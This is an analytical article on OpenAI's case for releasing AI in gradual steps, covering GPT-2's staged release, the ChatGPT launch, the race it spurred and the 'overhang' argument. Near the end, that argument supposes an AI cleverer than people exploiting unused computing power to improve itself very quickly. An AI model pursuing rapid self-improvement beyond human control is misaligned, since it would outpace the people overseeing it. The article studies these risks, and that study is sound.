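# OpenAI's case for gradual AI release and its account of the ChatGPT launch

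## Why does OpenAI say AI should be released in steps?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. As it works towards AGI, it releases successively stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to prepare the next, a policy called iterative deployment. OpenAI defends this as a safety policy as well as a way of getting useful products to people. It argues that if people meet AI in modest steps, no single release will come as a shock, and the company will have made its mistakes on weaker systems. The best-known test of that argument is ChatGPT, which OpenAI put online on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", its label for a free, openly unfinished release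 meant to gather feedback.

OpenAI was releasing models in steps before it had much of a theory about why it should. When it later argued for the practice, it often cited those early releases, especially that of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text itself. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and learned from 8 million web pages. It could write about a page of coherent English on a familiar topic, though it made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. AI researchers at the time usually published their models in full. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not do so because people might use GPT-2 to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale.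 It published a much smaller version, called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released the rest of the model over nine months.

| 2019 | Size of the version | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the smallest version and withheld the others |
| May | 355 million | Published it, and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security |
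| August | 774 million | Published it while four research institutions studied the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model |

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no such timetable but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it named the procedure "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people had time to assess them, discuss their implications and look at the effects after each stage. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped this would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to large language models.

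Researchers used some of that time to study the model. A Cornell University team surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model in November. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay could limit access to such models only until other developers built their own. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models.

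*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers, a day after the GPT-2 announcement, as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract headlines. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran an appeal to OpenAI to open-source the model. It also ran a defence of OpenAI's decision, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to start weighing the misuse of what they published.

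OpenAI changed its method for GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the model on its own servers and offering access through an API, an interface that lets developers use the model in their own software for a fee. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would fund its research, smaller firms could use a model too big for them to run, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, whereas it could not recall a model once people had downloaded it. Access began with a private beta, and staff reviewed each customer's app before it went live.

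InstructGPT followed in January 2022. GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but poor at doing what a user asked. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though guessing how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures. To train it, OpenAI had people write example answers and rate the system's attempts, then adjusted GPT-3 accordingly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) records that some of the prompts in the training data came through the API, so customers of one model supplied material for the next, a direct example of iterative deployment.

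In a staged release, a developer publishes one system in parts and cannot take back a part once it is out. In iterative deployment, as OpenAI has mostly practised it since 2020, the company releases a series of different systems and keeps control of them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places such choices on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and says that more openness lets outsiders study a model better but leaves its maker less able to limit harm.

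### The 2023 essay and its premises

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023. He argues that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and that the best way to make it gradual is to release increasingly powerful systems along the way. His argument relies on two separate mechanisms.

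One of OpenAI's reasons is that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves. The economy can adjust, legislators can regulate, and people can work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". This process depends more on impact (what changes in the world because people use a model) than on capability (what the model can do), because legislators have very little to react to when only a model's makers have used it.

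Gradual release is also meant to help the developer learn. Altman writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes planning "in a vacuum" very difficult, and he recommends "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" instead. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives decent evidence for this. In it, Miles Brundage, then on the company's policy staff, and his colleagues review nearly two years of the API. They had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but the misuse they found, among hundreds of people, included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies with GPT-3. They had also capped the length of the model's outputs because they thought propagandists would want long articles, but a pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on rule violations. They probably would not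 have learned either thing from a laboratory test. OpenAI (2024) added, in a comment to a US government agency, that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running downloaded copies.

Altman does not list his premises, but the argument needs at least four:

1. Progress comes in small steps. Otherwise neither society nor the developer gets a rehearsal before the system that matters.
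2. Early stakes are low. Learning from mistakes is a good method only when the mistakes are survivable.
3. Lessons carry over to stronger models. The developer's half of the argument fails without this.
4. Society can react between releases. The society half fails without this, however much the developer learns.

The low-stakes premise fits the record up to 2022 fairly well, since a company can detect and curb spam and abusive role-play. It will stop holding as stronger models raise the stakes. Altman allows for this when he writes that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

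Reaction time looks like the weakest of the four reasons. Nineteen months separated the GPT-3 API from InstructGPT, and ten months separated InstructGPT from ChatGPT. Legislatures often need longer than that to pass a single law. They also need to know what they are reacting to, and the 2022 retrospective is less encouraging about this than about misuse. OpenAI's staff thought their models might already be having significant effects on jobs, but wrote that they lacked a good understanding of the net effects. Outsiders, who didn't have OpenAI's usage data, were unlikely to understand them better. Altman also expects that even a transition that starts slowly will go "pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI can speed up its own development, which is when society would most need time to react.

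In the essay, Altman also thinks wider use of AI does good in itself and spreads power. He makes another argument about unused computing power, or "overhang", which applies mostly to the ChatGPT launch. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, and named money first among its reasons for the API. This motive does not make the safety argument wrong, but it gave OpenAI a reason to release products anyway, so outsiders can infer little from its continued releases about how strong the company finds that argument.

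### Continuous progress and the quarrel over GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new rationale for the policy. OpenAI used to hold a discontinuous view of AGI, expecting a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now holds a continuous view, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they appear. On the continuous view, they try to make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

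Altman had already written in 2023 that the first AGI would be a point on a continuum. In that essay, he treated gradual change chiefly as a goal that releasing in steps would help bring about. In 2025, OpenAI treats it more as a fact about the technology and derives its release policy from it.

Even if this fact is granted, it does not settle the small-steps premise, because capability can grow smoothly inside a company while the public sees jumps, depending on how often the company releases. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a related doubt in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from what came before. OpenAI is itself careful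 about whether lessons carry over, calling insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive". This is a sizeable qualification, since the same document announces a "new paradigm" of models that reason step by step before they answer.

OpenAI illustrates the two views with its own history. It says that withholding GPT-2 reflected the discontinuous view and showed "outsized caution". It calls the ChatGPT launch a "Rorschach test", meaning that people's reactions depended on what they already believed: those who expected a jump saw a setback for safety, while those who expected continuity saw a chance to learn. This account is a little too convenient, since a person can hold the continuous view and still object to the launch, for instance because it made competitors hurry. In 2023, Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible risks of deployment.

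The GPT-2 example drew the sharper reply, from Brundage, who had helped write the original GPT-2 announcement and had since left OpenAI. Nolan reports that he praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, and that none of this had depended on a belief that AGI would come in a jump. He worried more about the burden of proof. He read the passage as dismissing concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping." He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

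Brundage is right about the history. In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI gave misuse of generated text as its reason for holding back and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Its stated purpose for staged release was nearly the same as the argument about society that Altman made four years later. Only a year before the disputed document, in a comment to the US government, OpenAI described the history much as Brundage does, from GPT-2's staged release through the GPT-3 API to iterative deployment, and did not suggest that its earlier caution had been excessive.

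It is harder to say whether the caution was justified. The full model has been public since November 2019, and OpenAI now considers the worry misplaced, which suggests that an immediate release would have done little damage. But OpenAI did not know this in February 2019, and found out by releasing smaller versions first and watching what people did with them. The caution may have been sensible even if it proved unnecessary, and it delayed the full release by nine months.

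### What "Our principles" keeps and changes

OpenAI restated its commitments on 26 April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps iterative deployment and ranks it among "the most important things we've figured out". It also repeats that society and technology "co-evolve", and adds that this takes time. Altman calls the nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", as the 2025 document had implied, but he now says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He therefore agrees with Brundage that iterative deployment traces back to GPT-2, but disagrees with him about whether the caution was warranted.

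The contrast between continuous and discontinuous progress no longer appears. Altman instead writes that AI development has brought many surprises and that the behaviour of new systems will become harder to predict. If so, lessons from the last model may be less useful for preparing for the next one.

The main addition is a principle called resilience, which Altman describes as an expansion of iterative deployment. The 2023 essay mostly assumed that society would adapt if it had time. OpenAI now expects adaptation to take organised work, such as developing countermeasures that work against any new pathogen, or quickly securing open-source software with the same models that could help attackers. Altman says that deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. He also foresees periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding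 further", and periods when it gives users less freedom for the sake of resilience.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. Altman still cited that promise in 2023. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the new document does not mention it, and finds less emphasis on AGI generally. Altman does not say that OpenAI has withdrawn the promise. The new document also omits the 2023 essay's call for independent audits before new releases.

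The document's position on the burden of proof is closer to Brundage's than its verdict on GPT-2 suggests. Under the heading of empowerment, Altman commits OpenAI to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and to relaxing limits as evidence comes in, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they expected AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". In 2023 OpenAI had expected gradual release itself to provide time to adapt, but by June 2026 its leaders thought that somebody might have to slow development to leave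 enough time between steps.

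## What does OpenAI say happened when it launched ChatGPT?

OpenAI's leaders say they saw the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a small step with an old model, and they did not think they were releasing AI faster than society could keep up with. Most of what the public knows about the launch comes from interviews that people who worked on it gave between January 2023 and 2026. They agree that the response surprised them, but they differ on why OpenAI launched when it did.

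### The research preview

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT that could hold a conversation. OpenAI listed many faults, including that ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong answers, sometimes answered a question correctly only after it was reworded slightly, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. Users who reported problems could win up to $500 in API credits. On launch day, before anyone knew how the launch would go, OpenAI was already calling the release the latest step in its policy of gradual release, or "iterative deployment". It said it would carry the lessons into more capable systems.

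Altman was just as modest on Twitter, calling ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release" in a thread that Willison (2025) reprints on his software blog. People inside the company called it a "low-key research preview". The phrase became such a joke that employees put it on laptop stickers, according to a November 2023 article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023).

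OpenAI also treated the launch as a small step in its safety review. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told him the team had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5, the model underneath it, was already in use. Staff and outside groups tried to get bad outputs from ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 also produced the ones they found. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said the standard was whether ChatGPT was more factually accurate and safer than existing models. "Limited evaluations" suggested it was slightly better.

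This is a reasonable way to check a model, but it compares outputs without accounting for how many people will see them. Agarwal said afterwards that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems OpenAI already knew about critical. Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics.

Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model. He was presumably speaking loosely, since The Atlantic reported that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened.

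### How OpenAI decided to launch

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the chatbot to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked its conversational interface and put a similar one on GPT-3.5. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) adds that OpenAI first wanted the chat interface to help improve its language models, since users constantly show a chatbot where it has gone wrong.

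Early testers didn't take to the chatbot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said of the general chatbot in a February 2023 Forbes article, which Willison also quotes. OpenAI revived the general chatbot in November 2022, a move Brockman described to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary".

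The accounts of the testing are hard to reconcile. The Verge describes about 50 friends and family members, roughly 10 percent of whom used the prototype every day, including two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman remembered about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that the private beta had given the team confidence. These accounts may refer to different groups of testers. None of this would have justified a bold forecast, since only about five people in The Verge's account used the prototype daily.

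They also disagree about who decided to launch ChatGPT. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that Altman also wanted an early release. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that most people were against launching with GPT-3.5 and that he finally said, "Let's do it."

Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) says, citing The New York Times, that Altman approved the launch two weeks beforehand. The Verge also describes a two-week sprint, for which the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans, while Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* says the sprint lasted ten days. On a 2025 OpenAI podcast, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, recalled "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had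 asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of its answers acceptable. At about the same time, the team dropped the planned name, "Chat with GPT-3.5".

### The guesses and the user figures

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. According to The Atlantic, the highest guess was 100,000, or about 14,000 new users a day. Brockman then announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days, an average of 200,000 a day, which is about 14 times the rate of the highest guess.

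The Verge describes a poll on Slack, the company's messaging system, in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, which was 20 to 100 times too low. One person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. This conflicts with The Atlantic's top guess of 100,000, unless there were two polls or nobody entered the million as a bet. Senior people also underestimated the response. The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which would match The Atlantic's top guess.

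The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million monthly active users by January 2023, came from a study by the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. UBS based its estimate on data from the analytics firm Similarweb, and Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Two people with knowledge of the figures gave The New York Times a much lower number, more than 30 million users two months after launch, with about five million visits a day. Willison thought the Times figure was much more reliable because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) gave its own estimate of just over 5 million.

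A service can't have more monthly users than total users, so the first two figures can't both be right if they count people in the same way. The insiders' figure of 30 million looks like the best of the three. It makes it less certain that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, but it still means the number of users grew thirtyfold in under two months.

Staff took several days to believe how fast ChatGPT was growing. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the podcast that he first wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On the second day he thought it might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users, on the third he expected it to die off, and by the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. Altman says that he recognised the pattern by the fifth day, because he had watched other start-ups grow like this, and that he warned the company what was coming.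 But the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, was at OpenAI at the time and remembers Altman telling the staff Christmas party several weeks later that the excitement would die down, so hindsight may have affected Altman's account.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's popularity surprised it suits the company, since a company that did not foresee a frenzy can hardly have set out to cause one, but its conduct supports the claim. A company expecting millions of users would have prepared better. OpenAI launched just before the winter holidays, without a feature for saving past conversations, on systems that were not ready for a popular product. It ran out of graphics chips and database connections, and its login system became a bottleneck. According to Forbes, it moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training, while work on GPT-4 became a lower priority.

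### Why the people who built it misjudged it

OpenAI's staff judged ChatGPT mainly by its capability, which had barely changed. Schulman told Heaven that it did not differ substantially from earlier models on standard benchmarks. Leike said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Altman put the figure at about ten months at a January 2023 investors' event in San Francisco run by the media company StrictlyVC. The launch post supports his account, since it says that the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. However, the version OpenAI had tuned for dialogue was new to the public.

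Demand seemed limited during those months of availability. According to Altman, GPT-3 had found a real market in only one category, writing advertising copy. He also said OpenAI had kept urging developers to build a chat product, but they "wouldn't quite do it". OpenAI's own rules may have contributed to this, because they prohibited many kinds of chatbot for a long time.

Other chatbots had not done well either. OpenAI had shown one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, and it drew almost no interest. Meta had just taken its Galactica bot offline after it produced false research.

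Staff were also comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, a better model that had finished training in about August 2022 and that they had grown used to. Most outsiders had never used even GPT-3. Brockman says he made a "prediction error" in not expecting people to love GPT-3.5, and that once OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. Chen said similarly on the podcast that people who build these models adapt to them so quickly that they struggle to see them as an outsider would.

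The launch therefore caused a jump in impact even though capability hardly changed. This is a problem for the argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt, because society has to adapt to impact. OpenAI could measure the change in capability, which was small, but it had no comparable way to measure the change in impact, and its best guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Turley takes the episode as support for releasing early, because it reminds him "how wrong we all are when it comes to AI" and why frequent contact with reality matters. He is right that more discussion inside the company would probably not have revealed the demand, since staff had already had the prototype for months. But if OpenAI can learn how big a release will be only by making it, it cannot promise beforehand that the release will be modest.

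### Chat format, free access and further training

ChatGPT differed from what OpenAI already offered in at least three ways, and all three reached the public on the same day. The evidence gives only a rough idea of how much each contributed.

Further training mattered more than the benchmarks suggest, because it made improvements that an ordinary user would notice at once, even if a standard test did not detect them. Fedus said the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process a little, and that the data turned out to have "a big positive impact". In an example from OpenAI's launch post, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT played along and described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 before imagining what he would make of the place. Schulman also thought ChatGPT was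 better at working out what a user meant.

The chat format let people get what they wanted through conversation, whereas earlier models had required a carefully worded prompt. Altman had seen signs that people wanted this, as developers were already chatting with the models in the Playground, OpenAI's page for testing them. The effects of format and training are hard to separate, however, because much of the new training material was dialogue in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's.

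The effect of free public access is easier to isolate because the testers had the chat format and some version of the further training, and paid nothing, yet most of them did not use the prototype every day. Format and training were apparently not enough to make a small private group enthusiastic. Once ChatGPT was public, people could see how others used it. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots, each of which would have given readers an idea of what to ask, something Brockman's early testers had lacked. Public access therefore probably helped by showing people what to do with ChatGPT, as well as by letting them try it for free. This is an inference from small groups who used early versions, and OpenAI never released the same model with one of the three features missing. Leike answered "we don't understand. We don't know" when Heaven asked what had made ChatGPT spread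 so fast.

### Why November, and who knew

In the launch post, OpenAI said it was releasing ChatGPT to get feedback. Its leaders have since added other reasons. Altman said in 2025 that the original plan was to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. He had come to think that releasing GPT-4 and the chat interface together would feel to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation, so he wanted to release the interface first with the weaker model. Brockman said in 2026 that he wanted to test the infrastructure before GPT-4, the model he expected to change the world, had to run on it.

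Altman's reason is close to the theory of iterative deployment, and he is probably right that GPT-4 would have caused an even bigger stir. But he also says that OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, which would have given the public at most two months to get used to ChatGPT first. GPT-4 actually came out in March 2023, which still left very little time for institutions that needed to respond.

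Journalists' accounts put more emphasis on competition. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders wanted to get ahead of a competitor's chatbot and that some staff thought the release was rushed. Its article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The New York Times also found that people at OpenAI were worried about rivals reaching the market first. Competition explains the hurry better than Altman's account does, because a company that only wanted to spread out two shocks could have taken its time over the first. Turley offers a more innocent explanation for the deadline, that the team wanted to release something before the holidays. These motives are compatible, and different people in the company may well have had different ones.

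OpenAI was also raising money when it launched ChatGPT, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the launch with the funding round. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence, and nothing beyond the timing suggests that it planned the launch with investors in mind.

The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which controlled the company, apparently had no say in the launch. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and plainly knew, so she must have meant the members from outside the company. Fortune (2024) reports the remark as part of her wider accusation that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to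 it. She made the accusation while defending the board's decision to fire him in November 2023, which it reversed within days.

OpenAI referred reporters to a statement by Bret Taylor, who had since become the board's chair. Taylor said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". According to PYMNTS, he added that an independent review had found that the earlier board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security. These remarks address the firing but do not dispute Toner's statement about the launch.

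If the executives really thought ChatGPT was a minor demo, they may have seen no reason to mention it to the outside directors. That would make the omission less sinister, but part of the directors' job was to question such judgements, which they could not do without knowing about the release.

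## Did the ChatGPT launch prevent a shock or cause one?

Critics of the ChatGPT launch think it started a race in which other companies released AI sooner, and checked it less carefully, than they otherwise would have. In their view, this took away some of the time to adapt that gradual release was meant to give society. OpenAI calls this danger "acceleration risk" in the GPT-4 system card, a safety document it published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It uses the term for the risk that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and makes powerful AI arrive earlier.

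The answer depends largely on what people compare the launch with. OpenAI's leaders compare it with a later and bigger debut, such as one with GPT-4, while critics compare it with an industry that had carried on at its old pace. Both could be right, since the launch may have prepared the public for GPT-4 and also sped up the industry afterwards.

### What followed the launch and what it caused

Google reacted within weeks. Grant and Metz (2022) broke the story in The New York Times, drawing on a memo and an audio recording. They reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. On 22 December 2022, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed the news that Google saw tools like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. By January, Google planned to unveil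 more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a later Times report excerpted on Slashdot.

In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. In early March, CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023) reported that virtually every major Chinese technology company was keen to build a chatbot and that Baidu's was due within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

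ChatGPT did not cause all of this. The evidence of its influence is strongest for Google, whose internal memo names ChatGPT as the reason for the upheaval. Google already had its own language models and a commercial reason to release them slowly. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who runs a start-up, told Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer don't click on advertisements. After ChatGPT launched, waiting looked worse for Google's business than releasing its models.

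Bing is a less clear case, because OpenAI supplied the model and helped Microsoft launch it, so it was partly OpenAI's own next release. China's government had treated AI as a strategic priority since at least 2017, so ChatGPT probably steered an existing effort towards chatbots. GPT-4 had finished training months before ChatGPT came out. The signatories of the pause letter asked labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which suggests that the general pace of development alarmed them more than ChatGPT did.

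The launch therefore hurried other companies' releases. It plausibly hurried the underlying research too, by drawing money into AI, but that is harder to show. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that massively increased use of AI, interest in it and spending on it. He leaves open whether this was good or bad on balance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40 percent of the stock market tied to AI. Some of this investment probably would not have happened without ChatGPT, but nobody can say how much.

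### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate how much the release would speed up its competitors. It recruited forecasters who had done well in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and method of selling GPT-4 would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3's would each reduce acceleration. The GPT-4 system card gives no figures for either effect. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the day it published the card and described the decision as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

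OpenAI also wrote that it had learned from recent deployments that a quiet launch may do little to limit acceleration when a release offers "novel accessible capabilities". It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits that launch, a low-key research preview that reached millions of people. If OpenAI meant ChatGPT, it had already seen one of the forecasters' two remedies fail, which strengthened the case for delay.

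OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4, and one reason it gave was acceleration risk. It released ChatGPT during those months. ChatGPT used a weaker model, but it hurried competitors while OpenAI was holding back GPT-4 partly to avoid that effect. Staff thought ChatGPT was a minor release, so they had little reason to ask forecasters about it. If a company studies acceleration risk only for launches it expects to be important, it will miss the risk from launches it underestimates.

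OpenAI also looked at how GPT-4 might affect international stability. Using forecasting methods it called experimental, it concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products in other countries. CNAS described similar demand in China that month.

### Anthropic's delay, and whether a rival would have launched anyway

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses this delay. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. A company's claim to care about safety is easier to believe when the company gives up revenue for it.

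In the paper's most disputed passage, quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised Anthropic for avoiding "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Their example was Google, which had created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. The green lane is better evidence that Google hurried than that its standards fell, since a faster review is not always a worse one. They also thought the GPT-4 system card had failed as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the ChatGPT launch overshadowed it.

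Toner was then on OpenAI's board. Altman reprimanded her by email, saying the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Futurism. She later said that tensions between Altman and the board came to a head after she published it, Fortune reported. Toner and her colleagues wrote that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT to be relatively inconspicuous, and they criticised what happened next, although The Decoder describes the paper as accusing OpenAI of fuelling the hype on purpose.

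Defenders of the launch can reply that a competitor would soon have released a popular chatbot anyway. That seems likely, given that Anthropic had Claude, Google had comparable models and Meta had just tried to release Galactica. The launch may have brought the chatbot boom forward by months rather than years. But two of the most likely companies to release one were in no hurry, Google because of its advertising business and Anthropic by choice. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted to get ahead of Anthropic's chatbot. OpenAI therefore seems to have been racing a company that was holding back, and Anthropic's restraint did not reassure OpenAI.

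### Whether early releases buy time or spend it

The blogger Scott Alexander soon replied to Altman's 2023 essay in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by bringing dangerous AI closer, which leaves less time for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 forecasters on Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but by the time he wrote they expected it in 2031, cutting the researchers' expected time from twenty years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably over-reacted, and he blamed OpenAI's research in general, so only part of the change could be due to ChatGPT.

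Alexander also wrote that a company serious about gradual release would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped with Bing in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander's standard is too strict, because no society ever finishes adapting to a major technology. But OpenAI did not meet a much looser standard either, since few institutions could have done more than begin to respond in three months.

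He then suggested three reasons OpenAI might think that hurrying now would leave more time later, though he had not asked the company. First, a careful laboratory might build a lead and then slow down when AI became dangerous, because safety research is more useful on advanced systems than on weak ones. Second, an early scare might prompt governments and companies to act while they still had years to do it. The third was the overhang argument, which Altman makes himself.

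In his essay, Altman describes short timelines and a slow takeoff as the safest combination. If AGI comes soon, there will be less unused computing power for it to exploit, so it should improve more slowly. Alexander explains that researchers who push ahead now will find the easy improvements in algorithms, and further progress will then depend on building bigger computers, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. If they hold back, computers will keep improving while the easy discoveries remain unmade. An AI somewhat cleverer than people could then make those discoveries itself and improve very quickly. Brockman argued similarly at TED in April 2023 that if nobody puts the available pieces together now, whoever eventually does will have something very powerful, and nobody will have had time to adjust.

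OpenAI's case for gradual release defends the ChatGPT launch fairly well, since a first chatbot built on GPT-4 would probably have startled the public more.

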